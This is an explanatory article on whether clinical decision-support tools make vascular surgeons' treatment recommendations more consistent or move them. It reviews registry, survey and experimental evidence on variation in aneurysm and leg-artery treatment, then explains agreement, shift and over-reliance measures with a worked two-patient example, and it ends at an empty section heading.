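# Do clinical AI tools make doctors' decisions more consistent, or move them? The evidence from vascular treatment

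## Why vascular specialists recommend different treatments

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, measurement or recommendation but leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers hope to use it in several fields, including vascular surgery, the specialty that treats diseased arteries and veins. In *Artificial intelligence-based decision support systems and their role in vascular surgery*, Ayyalasomayajula, Veen and colleagues call the specialty a relevant case because it depends on imaging, estimates of each patient's risk and complicated choices around surgery. Vascular specialists also disagree a good deal. One surgeon may look at a scan and recommend an operation where a colleague would repeat the scan in six months. Software that gave both the same extra information might bring their recommendations closer together.

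Suppose fifteen surgeons look at one patient's scan, and eight would operate while seven would wait. They then see a tool's output, such as a map of weak areas in the artery wall, and decide again. If thirteen now choose to operate, the group agrees more and operates more. If thirteen choose to wait, agreement rises by the same amount, but the group operates less. If only two of the fifteen had favoured surgery at first and the tool raised that number to seven, the group would operate more but agree less. Here, standardisation means a fall in unexplained differences between clinicians judging the same patients, and a shift means a change in the average decision. A tool can cause either without the other, and neither is proof that patients fared better.

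### Aneurysms and blocked leg arteries

An abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA) is a local widening of the main artery in the abdomen. It rarely causes symptoms until it ruptures, and rupture is often fatal. Waton, Johal and colleagues (2025) found in *State of the Nation Report 2025*, the UK National Vascular Registry's yearly audit, that about 35% of people who had emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm between 2022 and 2024 died in hospital. This figure excludes people who never reached the operating theatre.

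Surgeons therefore try to repair an aneurysm before it bursts. Repair has its own risks, so for small aneurysms they prefer surveillance, which means scanning repeatedly and operating only if the aneurysm grows. They usually consider repair once the diameter reaches 5.5 cm. Diameter alone is a crude predictor of rupture, so Ayyalasomayajula and colleagues list better prediction as one of the aims of AI in this field.

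Guidelines also disagree about the threshold for women. At smaller diameters, a woman's aneurysm is about four times as likely to rupture as a man's, according to *Impact of patient sex on selection for abdominal aortic aneurysm repair* (Pouncey, Loría-Rebolledo and colleagues, 2025). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence nevertheless recommends the same threshold for both sexes, while other guidelines set a lower one for women or say the right one is unknown. In practice, 323 of the 2,511 planned repairs in 2024 were for aneurysms below the 5.5 cm threshold, according to *Supplementary Materials for the 2025 Report* (Waton, Johal and colleagues, 2025). Only 227 of the 2,511 patients were women, so a lower threshold for women cannot explain all 323. Rapid growth or symptoms may explain many of the rest.

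A surgeon who decides to repair an aneurysm has two main methods. In open repair the surgeon opens the abdomen, clamps the aorta and sews in an artificial graft. In endovascular aneurysm repair (EVAR) the operator passes a folded stent graft up through the arteries from the groin and opens it inside the aneurysm, so that blood flows through the graft and no longer presses on the weakened wall. The immediate attraction of EVAR is that fewer patients die in hospital (0.3% against 3.1% after open repair in the registry's 2024 figures) and the typical stay is shorter (two days against seven). The EVAR patients had these better results even though they were much older, with 60% aged 76 or over compared with 21% of those who had open surgery.

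Hospital deaths don't include later problems, however. Blood can leak around a stent graft into the aneurysm (an endoleak), and some grafts need further procedures years later, which matters more to a patient of 60 than to one of 85. EVAR also requires a stretch of healthy aorta (the "neck") where the graft can seal, and pelvic arteries wide enough for the device to pass through.

Specialists face a similar choice in treating peripheral arterial disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs. The milder form, intermittent claudication, causes pain on walking. The most severe form, chronic limb-threatening ischaemia, causes pain at rest, ulcers or gangrene, and can lead to amputation. A surgeon can build a bypass around the blockage, using one of the patient's own veins or an artificial tube. An endovascular operator can instead open the artery from inside with a balloon,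 and often a stent. Some patients have both treatments in one session. UK hospitals reported 16,618 procedures to restore blood flow to the legs in 2024, of which 9,636 were endovascular and 6,982 were open surgery or a combination of the two.

### Warranted and unwarranted variation

Much of this variation is warranted. A 58-year-old with a short aortic neck and a frail 84-year-old with good anatomy should get different advice. So should two similar patients if one dreads major surgery and the other dreads a lifetime of follow-up scans. Variation is unwarranted when patients' conditions and preferences do not explain it.

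Differences in training and skill are an obvious reason. *Investigator Attitudes on Equipoise and Practice Patterns in the BEST-CLI Trial*, by Farber, Siracuse and colleagues, reports a survey of specialists who had taken part in a large trial comparing bypass with endovascular treatment for limb-threatening ischaemia. The survey took place in 2022, after the trial had ended but before its results were announced. Respondents said that factors unrelated to the patient influenced which treatment they chose. Nearly 46% cited their personal skill set, 30% the availability of an operating room or endovascular suite, and 18% their own schedule. Only about one in five of the 1,180 investigators replied, so the percentages are rough, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate and the true figures could well be higher.

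Uncertain evidence leaves specialists room to follow habit. In the same survey, 31% of vascular surgeons thought that bypass and endovascular treatment were evenly balanced for patients with major tissue loss, down from 44% in a 2010 survey. Specialists also disagreed on whether trying endovascular treatment first can compromise later surgery, and 53% rejected the claim that it does not. Only 15% always or usually used a risk calculator.

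Whether these differences are "unwarranted" is debatable, since two surgeons can reasonably choose different treatments when the evidence favours neither. Even so, a patient's treatment still depends on which surgeon they are referred to. If the two treatments are equally good, getting every surgeon to choose the same one makes care more predictable but doesn't make patients healthier.

Payment is another source of differences in what specialists recommend. Nearly twenty years ago the administrators of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, tried to contain hospital costs by moving common vascular procedures to outpatient settings. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, reported that the high rates paid for office-based treatment fuelled a boom in procedures. A later review by the health department's inspector general found that $105 million of Medicare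 payments in 2023 may have gone to unnecessary procedures. That was about a fifth of all office-based vascular payments that year. About 140 doctors received the money, with most of it going to just 26 of them. Those 26 treated more than four times as many Medicare patients as comparable physicians and performed twice as many procedures per patient.

The inspector general did not try to determine whether any of these doctors had committed fraud or abuse, and unusual billing can have an innocent explanation, such as a practice that takes the hardest referrals. But ProPublica's own analysis of Medicare claims found that nearly one in four patients who had the invasive procedures were in the early stages of disease, when best practice is to avoid them.

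### How large the differences are

Hospital records mix the two kinds of variation, because no two surgeons treat the same patients. The cleanest way to separate them is to show everyone the same hypothetical patients. Pouncey and colleagues did this with a discrete choice experiment, a survey method from economics for inferring what people value from their choices between described options.

They gave 182 consultant vascular surgeons from several continents 16 short cases each. Every case combined six attributes: the patient's sex, age (52 to 88), anaesthetic risk, attitude to surgery, aneurysm diameter (50 to 65 mm) and anatomy. For each one the surgeon had to say whether to offer repair, and then, assuming repair went ahead, whether to prefer EVAR. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each attribute adds to or subtracts from the appeal of operating. Dividing an attribute's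 coefficient by the coefficient for one millimetre of diameter converts its influence into millimetres:

weight of an attribute in mm = β(attribute) / β(1 mm of diameter)

For a woman compared with a man, this comes to 1.12 / 0.29, so other things equal, surgeons treated a woman's aneurysm as though it were about 3.9 mm wider. Very high anaesthetic risk had the opposite effect, equivalent to the aneurysm being 4.3 mm narrower.

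Overall, surgeons chose repair in 65% of cases. Based on the cases alone, the model also predicted a rate close to 65% for each group of surgeons, so the difference between a group's actual and predicted rates measures how far its surgeons differ from their peers on the same patients. The 60 UK surgeons chose repair 547 times, against a predicted 620, and the 45 North American surgeons chose it 514 times, against a predicted 466. Since almost everyone answered all 16 cases, that is about 57% of cases for the UK group and 71% for the North Americans. The gap between the two groups was about as wide for EVAR, at roughly 54% and 69%.

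Recommendations also varied with career stage. Surgeons with under ten years' experience offered repair 777 times where the model predicted 725, while those with ten to twenty years offered it 646 times against a predicted 710. Early-career surgeons differed from those with more than twenty years' experience in the type of repair they chose. Each extra year of a patient's age increased early-career surgeons' preference for EVAR about three times as much as it did for the most experienced group. Surgeons who used EVAR least in their own practice offered slightly fewer repairs than predicted (301 against 319), which suggests that surgeons' comfort with a technique may affect whether they operate as well as which method they choose.

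A gap of 14 percentage points on identical patients is strong evidence that something other than the patient affects what surgeons recommend, but weaker evidence of what that is. National guidelines, equipment and payment all differ between Britain and North America, and the researchers acknowledge that local resources may have affected how surgeons interpreted phrases such as "complex repair". They also compared groups of surgeons one characteristic at a time, so part of the career effect could be a country effect, or the reverse. The patients were hypothetical, so surgeons could not test their fitness or talk to them. At least one result also looks clinically odd, because difficult access through the pelvic arteries, taken alone, made surgeons more willing to offer repair.

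Each surgeon in the experiment also saw one case twice. The second time, 15 of the 182 surgeons (8%) reversed their decision on repair, and 34 (19%) reversed their choice between EVAR and open surgery. Some of the apparent disagreement between surgeons therefore comes from individual surgeons being inconsistent. One repeated case is not enough to estimate an exact rate, because surgeons would reverse themselves more often on a borderline patient than on an easy one.

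Treatment also varies widely in practice. Across the UK, 62% of planned aneurysm repairs in 2024 were EVAR. Among the 59 units that Waton and colleagues compared, 10 used EVAR in more than 80% of cases, 7 used it in fewer than 40%, and 16 did more open repairs than EVARs. Chance explains some of this variation. An average unit did about 40 repairs, so even if it followed the national pattern exactly, its EVAR rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 77% in a given year. But 17 units were below 40% or above 80%, which is more than chance would produce, even allowing for the smallest units.

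It is harder to say how much of the spread is unwarranted, because these are raw shares and a unit with older patients should do more EVAR. Ian Chetter, president of the Vascular Society, wrote in the foreword to the supplementary materials that the ratio of open to endovascular treatment merits a closer look, which seems appropriately cautious. The hospital's role is clearer in emergencies. Surgeons used EVAR for 46% of ruptured aneurysms in 2024, up from 30% in 2018, but not every unit has the suitable theatre and trained on-call team needed to offer it at night.

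The registry covers only people who had a procedure, so it can't show how units differ in choosing between repair and surveillance, the decision on which the surgeons in the experiment diverged. For leg arteries, it also captured an estimated 58% of endovascular procedures against 89% of open ones, so a unit that appears to favour bypass may just have left more of its endovascular procedures unrecorded.

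### Disagreement within one hospital team

Treatment differs between countries and hospitals. In *Impact of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Decision Making in Vascular Surgery*, Prouse, Robaldo and colleagues (2023) tested whether colleagues who work together also differ in what they recommend. They studied a vascular service based in Lugano, Switzerland, where surgeons, interventional radiologists (who treat arteries from within under X-ray guidance) and angiologists (physicians who specialise in blood vessels) meet weekly to decide on treatment plans. For 400 case discussions between November 2019 and March 2021, participants wrote down their own recommendation before the meeting, in free text and in as much technical detail as they could. Two reviewers who had not attended then compared each recommendation with the team's decision.

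On average the individual recommendation matched the team's decision 71% of the time. "Junior" here means up to five years past specialty training.

| Participants | All 400 discussions | Aorta and pelvic arteries (131) | Peripheral arteries (98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior vascular surgeons | 82% | 81% | 87% |
| Junior vascular surgeons | 62% | 62% | 70% |
| Interventional radiologists | 71% | 77% | 78% |
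| Angiologists | 58% | 52% | 62% |

The reviewers applied a strict standard. They counted as disagreement a different date for the same operation, a different technique if evidence favoured one of the two, and an unjustified failure to propose anything. Prouse and colleagues attribute part of the angiologists' low score to unfamiliarity with technical details, since angiologists in Lugano do not perform procedures. The 29% of cases counted as mismatches therefore include many in which everyone agreed on the general approach.

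The 71% figure measures how often specialists agree with the team, not how often they agree with each other, which is called pairwise agreement. Two specialists who each match the team on 71% of patients could agree with each other on as few as 42% of patients, or on all of them if they always disagree with the team on the same patients and choose the same alternative.

The senior surgeons may have scored highly because they have the best judgement, or because they dominate the meeting, so that the team's decision is largely their own opinion. Prouse and colleagues raise this problem, along with groupthink, where people who disagree keep quiet. A fair test would have needed recommendations from specialists who took no part in the discussion, which was not feasible. The same problem arises whenever researchers treat a panel's verdict as the right answer, as many studies of AI tools do.

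### Changing decisions without AI

The Lugano team meetings also changed what patients were offered, with no software beyond a shared form. If each specialist had acted alone, more than a quarter of their plans would have differed from the one the patient received. In five discussions, the team settled on a treatment that no participant had proposed beforehand. Clinicians carried out the team's plan in 96% of cases. Prouse and colleagues did not follow patients to see whether the revised plans worked better, so the study does not show whether the meetings improved decisions.

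UK teams discussed 86% of planned aneurysm repairs at such meetings in 2024, yet wide differences between units persisted. This may be because meetings pull colleagues towards their own hospital's custom, and customs differ between hospitals. Software used in many hospitals could in principle reduce these differences, but it could also spread the same mistake to every hospital using it. Meetings were also uncommon in the US-led survey of leg specialists, where 89% of respondents thought dedicated teams improved care but only 23% had one.

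Informing patients can also change the treatment. The OVIDIUS trial tested this in 13 Dutch hospitals, using tools that contained no AI. Patients got an online decision aid that described the options and included questions about what mattered to them and what they had understood. Clinicians got cards to go through with the patient and a three-hour training session with simulated consultations. The trial's protocol, *Improving shared decision-making in vascular surgery by implementing decision support tools*, specifies a stepped-wedge cluster-randomised design. Every hospital began with its usual practice, and a few switched to the tools every three months.

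The trial included 342 patients and nearly 400 recorded consultations. The trade news site Cardiovascular Business reported that the average score for how well clinicians involved patients in the decision rose from 28.7% to 37.8% of the maximum, a clear improvement, though the score was still poor. Patients' knowledge of their condition rose by a median of 13%. The share choosing a non-surgical option rose from 21.4% to 28.8% among people with aneurysms, and from 16% to 32% among those with intermittent claudication.

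Pouncey and colleagues cite the aneurysm result as showing that patients were more likely to choose non-operative treatment after shared decision-making, but it rests on 87 people. However those patients were divided between usual practice and the new practice, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The doubling among the 143 patients with claudication is harder to dismiss. But a stepped-wedge trial collects most of its new-practice patients later than its usual-practice ones, so a plain comparison of percentages does not separate the effect of the tools from other changes in Dutch clinics over the same months.

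If the claudication result holds, it is a shift towards less surgery, and probably a welcome one because it came from patients who knew more about their options. The trial did not measure whether two surgeons advising the same patient would have agreed more often, and they might well not have. Better-informed patients with different priorities should receive different treatments, so some of the remaining variation would be warranted.

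## How to measure agreement, shift and over-reliance

An invented example shows why researchers need several measures. Ten surgeons judge two patients with aneurysms. Patient A needs repair and patient B does not. Working alone, six surgeons would repair A's aneurysm and four would repair B's. They then judge both patients again after seeing advice from one of two decision support tools. With the first tool, which advises repair for both patients, nine surgeons choose repair for each. With the second, which correctly advises repair only for A, nine choose repair for A and one chooses it for B. The surgeons follow both tools about equally closely, but the first leads nearly all of them to offer B an unnecessary operation.

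### Agreement between clinicians

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of clinicians who make the same decision about the same patient. If k out of n clinicians choose repair, then

pairwise agreement = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Ten surgeons make 45 pairs. If six choose repair and four choose waiting, 15 pairs agree on repair and 6 agree on waiting, so agreement is 21/45, or 0.47. If they split nine to one, 36 pairs agree, so agreement is 0.80. When there are several patients, researchers average agreement across them.

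The measure is easy to interpret because it is the chance that a patient who asks two of these surgeons will get the same answer from both. But it includes agreement that would arise by luck. Surgeons who tossed coins would agree about half the time, and surgeons who each recommended repair for a random 90% of patients would agree 82% of the time.

Kappa statistics subtract this chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Both have the form

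kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a choice between two options, chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all decisions in favour of repair. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The measures for the example are below, where accuracy is the share of the 20 decisions that are right.

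| | Surgeons alone | Tool advising repair for both | Tool right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repair A (needs it) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Would repair B (does not) | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Repair rate | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.07 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

Pairwise agreement is identical for the harmful tool and the helpful one. Kappa differs, at 0.60 for the helpful tool and −0.11 for the harmful one, but it cannot replace a reference standard, which is an independent way of establishing the right answer, because its formula has no term for what the patients needed. If both patients had needed repair, the tool that advised repair for both would have raised accuracy from 50% to 90%, but its kappa would still be −0.11 because the surgeons' votes would be the same. If only B had needed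 repair, the tool with a kappa of 0.60 would have left the surgeons wrong in 18 of 20 decisions.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common each decision is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a veterinary example in which two examiners judged from the eyes of 60 dogs whether the animals were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%). Almost all of these were passes, so chance agreement was high and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and fails about equally common, but kept the number of disagreements at seven, kappa rose to 0.77.

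Fleiss' kappa has the same problem with more than two raters, as *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* found with indicators of animal welfare. This matters for decision support because a tool that makes one decision more common changes p. Kappa can therefore fall after a shift towards repair even when more pairs of surgeons agree, as it does with the harmful tool.

The choice of patients affects kappa too. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. In the study, 86 French stroke specialists said whether they would choose the procedure for each of 41 patients. About a third of the patients met the entry criteria of successful trials, another third seemed unsuitable, and the rest fell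 in a grey zone. Kappa was well below 0.6, where "substantial" agreement begins on a widely used scale, though Kowalska and colleagues warn that the cut-offs in such scales are somewhat arbitrary. With fewer grey-zone patients, kappa would almost certainly have been higher. Fahed and colleagues reasonably defend the mix by arguing that nobody tests a balance by weighing objects of similar weight. But because kappa depends on the mix, it is hard to tell from kappa alone whether clinicians in one study agreed more than those in another.

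Some researchers prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to how common each decision is. Diestro, Fahed and colleagues (2024) chose Gwet's AC1 for *Clinical Uncertainty in Large Vessel Occlusion ischemic stroke (CULVO)*, a study comparing thrombectomy recommendations with and without automated images of blood flow in the brain. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two options it takes chance agreement to be 2p(1 − p), which gets smaller as one decision becomes more common. This keeps AC1 close to the observed agreement when nearly everyone chooses the same treatment. In the two-patient example, however, AC1 is 0.76 for the harmful tool and 0.60 for the helpful one, so a study reporting only AC1 would rank the harmful tool higher.

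A more informative addition is to report agreement separately for each decision. For two clinicians, let a be the number of patients for whom both choose repair, d the number for whom both choose to wait, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement. Then

agreement on repair = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on waiting = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the dogs' left eyes, agreement was 94% on passes but only 22% on fails. The purpose of the examination was to identify which dogs to exclude, and the overall agreement of 88% hid how little the examiners agreed on this.

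### Doses and other quantities

When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers usually measure the spread with the standard deviation (SD) or the coefficient of variation (CV). For n clinicians who recommend doses x₁ to xₙ for one patient, with mean x̄,

SD = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

CV = SD / x̄

The standard deviation is in the units of the dose. Dividing it by the average dose gives the coefficient of variation, which makes it easier to compare drugs or patients with very different needs. Researchers have to calculate the spread between clinicians for each patient before averaging over patients. If they pool all the doses first, the result includes warranted differences between patients, such as a larger dose for a heavier patient.

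A shift can distort the CV. Suppose five clinicians recommend 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 mg for the same patient. The mean is 8 mg, the SD is about 3.2 mg and the CV is 40%. If a tool leads every clinician to add 8 mg, the SD stays the same but the mean doubles, so the CV falls to 20%. A reader who saw only the CV might think the tool had halved the variation, although the clinicians still differ by as many milligrams as before. Neither measure shows whether 8 mg or 16 mg is the better dose.

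### Changes in the treatment rate

The usual measure of a shift is simply

change in treatment rate = rate with the tool − rate without it

The harmful tool raises the repair rate by 40 percentage points, while the helpful one leaves it at 50%. A tool can change decisions without changing this rate. With the helpful tool, at least three more surgeons choose to repair A and at least three fewer choose to repair B, so at least six of the 20 decisions change. If both patients had needed repair, the extra 40 points would all have been improvements, so a large change does not prove harm.

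Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. In the French study, neurologists and the specialists who perform thrombectomy chose the procedure at similar average rates, but individual rates ranged from 30% to 90% among neurologists and from 37% to 98% among thrombectomy specialists. Two clinicians with the same rate may also disagree about which patients to treat. If each chooses thrombectomy for half of the patients, they may choose opposite halves. Researchers therefore need both the rate for each clinician and the votes for each patient.

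### Following right and wrong advice

To find out how much clinicians rely on a tool, researchers compare the first decision, the advice and the final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch rate, under the name "switch fraction", as

switch rate = decisions switched to match the advice / decisions that first differed from the advice

Suppose no surgeon in the example moves away from the advice. The harmful tool's advice differs from ten first decisions, and the surgeons switch eight of them, a rate of 80%. The helpful tool's advice differs from eight, and they switch six, a rate of 75%. The similar rates show that both tools influence the surgeons, but they do not show that one tool is wrong about patient B.

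Clinicians also change their minds without any advice, as some surgeons did in the aneurysm experiment by Pouncey and colleagues. In the thrombectomy study, at least a quarter of the clinicians who answered twice reversed their decisions on 7 of the 41 patients. If a study collects first and final decisions weeks apart, the tool will not have caused all of the switches. Comparing them with the switches of clinicians who decide twice without help would give a better estimate of the tool's influence.

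For numbers, such as a dose or an estimated risk of rupture, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A surgeon who first puts the risk at 20%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the surgeon ignored the advice, and 1 means that the surgeon adopted it completely. The weight is negative if the surgeon moves away from the advice and above 1 if the surgeon moves past it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. If the surgeon starts at 50%, sees 51% and settles on 53%, the weight is 3, although the estimate has changed by only three percentage points. Like the switch rate, the weight of advice measures influence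 whether the advice is good or bad.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires a reference standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out the eight possible combinations of right and wrong first decisions, advice and final decisions. When the first decision already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer how much the person relied on it (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025), so only four of the combinations are informative.

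| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The clinician corrects a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician keeps a right decision |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two shares summarise them. Researchers call the first relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance, but plainer names are easier to remember:

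share corrected = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice

share kept = right first decisions kept after wrong advice / all right first decisions that met wrong advice

With the harmful tool, four surgeons were initially wrong about patient A and received correct advice. Three of them corrected themselves, so the share corrected is 75%. Six surgeons were initially right about patient B and received wrong advice. Only one kept the right answer, so the share kept is 17%. With the helpful tool, the share corrected is again 75% (six of eight), but the share kept cannot be calculated because that tool never gave wrong advice. A study in which the tool is always right therefore cannot measure over-reliance.

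Definitions of over-reliance vary. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used an older approach that counts as over-reliance any wrong final decision that matches wrong advice, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. By that count, nine of the ten surgeons over-relied on the harmful tool for patient B, but four of those nine had already wanted to operate before they saw the advice. The narrower definition used here counts only surgeons who switched from the right decision to the wrong one after seeing the advice. Five of the six who were right at first did so.

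A study needs to report both shares, because anything that makes people more willing to follow advice tends to raise the share corrected and lower the share kept. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern when comparing ways to explain an AI's advice. Explanations with examples raised the share corrected compared with explanations that listed the features behind the prediction, but they lowered the share kept compared with no explanation. Reporting only the share corrected would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

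A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way, because it can rise just because people follow more advice and most of it is right, even if they get no better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But in one of the comparisons, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice.

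All of these measures work best when researchers record the first decision before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a further reason for this. If researchers know the person's own prediction, they can calculate the best performance possible from combining it with the AI's recommendation, and use that as a benchmark. They can also compare the result with the human alone and the AI alone. In the two-patient example, surgeons with the helpful tool reach 90%, which is better than their unaided 60% but worse than the 100% they would have reached by following the tool every time.

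A questionnaire about trust cannot replace these records, since a clinician may report high trust in a tool merely because it usually agrees with them. Yet *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found that trust is one of the most common things to measure, along with understanding and performance. In 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, typically people recruited online to do short tasks. It is therefore safer to reuse the methods of these experiments in clinical studies than to assume their percentages apply to clinicians.

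### Sensitivity and decision thresholds

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why surgeons might differ. One surgeon may be better at telling which patients need repair. Another may be equally perceptive but willing to operate on weaker evidence. The calculation starts with the hit rate H, the share of patients needing repair for whom the surgeon recommends it, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of patients not needing repair for whom the surgeon recommends it anyway. Then

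d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a surgeon who cannot tell the two groups of patients apart, and rises as the surgeon gets better at distinguishing them. The decision threshold, c, is 0 when the surgeon favours neither answer, negative when the surgeon is inclined to operate, and positive when the surgeon is inclined to wait.

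Treated as a single group, the ten surgeons without a tool have a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, which gives a d′ of 0.51 and a c of 0. The harmful tool lowers d′ to 0 and c to −1.28, which means the surgeons no longer distinguish between the two patients and lean strongly towards repair. The helpful tool raises d′ to 2.56 and leaves c at 0.

In this theory, a tool standardises surgeons' thresholds if it narrows the spread of c between surgeons, and shifts them if it moves the mean of c. For example, two surgeons might both have a d′ of 1.5 but have thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5. The first would repair 89% of the aneurysms that need it and 40% of those that do not, and the second would repair 60% and 11%. If half of their patients need repair, the first surgeon would operate on 65% of patients overall and the second on 35%.

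Suppose a tool brings both thresholds to 0 and does nothing else. Each surgeon then repairs 77% of the aneurysms that need repair and 23% of those that do not, and operates on half of all patients. The 30-point gap between their operation rates disappears, but the share of correct decisions rises only from 75% to 77%. The surgeons still disagree about some patients because they misjudge different ones. If the tool had instead lowered both thresholds by 0.5, both surgeons would have operated more, and the gap between their thresholds would have stayed the same.

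The best threshold can differ from 0. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the optimal threshold as the one that maximises the expected payoff, so it depends on how good or bad each result is. If missing a dangerous aneurysm is much worse than an unnecessary repair, surgeons should lean towards repair. A shift towards that threshold could help patients even if d′ did not change.

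The method needs a lot of data. Two patients are too few to estimate a surgeon's threshold. A surgeon who never makes one kind of error has a hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0%, and z is then infinite unless researchers apply a correction. The formulas above also assume that the evidence for repair follows bell curves of equal width among patients who need it and those who do not. Most importantly, researchers must know which patients needed repair.

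Some studies use the same formulas to measure how people respond to AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following right advice as a "hit" and following wrong advice as a "false alarm", so its c measures willingness to take advice, not willingness to treat. It analyses ten datasets, ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis by dermatologists to deepfake detection by the public. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and their own answer was right, they switched to its wrong one 20% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and generally reluctant to take either. In four of the datasets, different people had decided with and without the AI, so the researchers inferred the switches by comparing groups.

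### When nobody knows the right treatment

The example so far has assumed that patient A needs repair and patient B does not. Such an assumption is often reasonable for a diagnosis, because a laboratory can examine the tissue and settle whether a lesion was cancer, but a choice between treatments may have no agreed right answer. *Equipoise across the patient population* distinguishes individual equipoise, in which one clinician has no preference between treatments, from collective equipoise, in which the profession as a whole has no consensus. Collective equipoise can exist without individual equipoise, as when every surgeon in a hospital is confident but half favour one treatment and half the other.

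When there is no known right answer, researchers can still calculate pairwise agreement, kappa, treatment rates, switch rates and the weight of advice. They need a substitute for the right answer to calculate accuracy, d′, the treatment threshold c or either of the reliance shares. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used reliance measures on tasks with a fixed right answer. For treatment choices, the usual substitutes are patients' outcomes, guideline criteria and an expert panel's verdict.

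Patients care about outcomes, but each patient receives only one treatment. If a surgeon repairs an aneurysm and the patient does well, nobody learns whether it would have ruptured without the repair. Some patients also die after operations that they were right to have. Randomised trials deal with both problems by comparing the average outcomes of similar groups, but their findings apply only to the kinds of patients they enrol. The first successful thrombectomy trials mostly included people who arrived early, were under 80, had an easily reached clot and had little brain damage on their scans. As Fahed and colleagues point out, that left doctors to guess about everyone else. When one treatment is safer at first and the other lasts longer, the better outcome depends on the patient's priorities.

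Guideline criteria are quick to apply and give every study the same standard for judging decisions. But guidelines can contradict each other, as they do on the diameter at which to repair a woman's aneurysm, or become outdated. For patients who reach hospital between 6 and 24 hours after a stroke, North American guidelines recommended scans that measure how much brain tissue has already died, after two trials had used such scans to select patients. Diestro and colleagues describe three later trials that found that even patients with a large area of dead tissue may benefit from thrombectomy. A study that judged decisions by the earlier trials' criteria could have counted some good ones as mistakes. The comparison can also be circular, because software that applies a guideline's rules will score well against that guideline whether or not the rules are right.

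Decision support that doesn't use software can also spread a mistaken consensus. Fahed and colleagues describe a decision aid that asked women considering hormone therapy after menopause to weigh protection for the heart against a risk of breast cancer. Proper trials later showed that the therapy increased the risk of both heart disease and breast cancer. The women who used the aid may have made very consistent choices, but they were weighing the cancer risk against a benefit that did not exist.

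An expert panel can consider details that a guideline leaves out, such as unusual anatomy. But its verdict may just reflect the views of its most senior members, as with the Lugano team. Having the experts vote separately removes that influence, but the majority will still be wrong on cases that mislead most people. Berger and colleagues tested having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, break ties between the AI and the first person. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time. Researchers could keep only the patients on whom a panel is almost unanimous, but they would lose the borderline patients for whom surgeons most want help.

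The mix of patients in the thrombectomy study suggests a partial solution. Some patients clearly meet the criteria of trials that showed a benefit, and others clearly have nothing to gain. In both groups, researchers can count right and wrong decisions with some confidence, and so measure over-reliance. For grey-zone patients, they can report how far a tool changes agreement and treatment rates without claiming that the decisions got better or worse. Fahed and colleagues would go further and treat persistent disagreement about such patients as a reason to run a randomised trial of the treatments themselves.

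## Aortic weakness maps and the decision to repair small aneurysms

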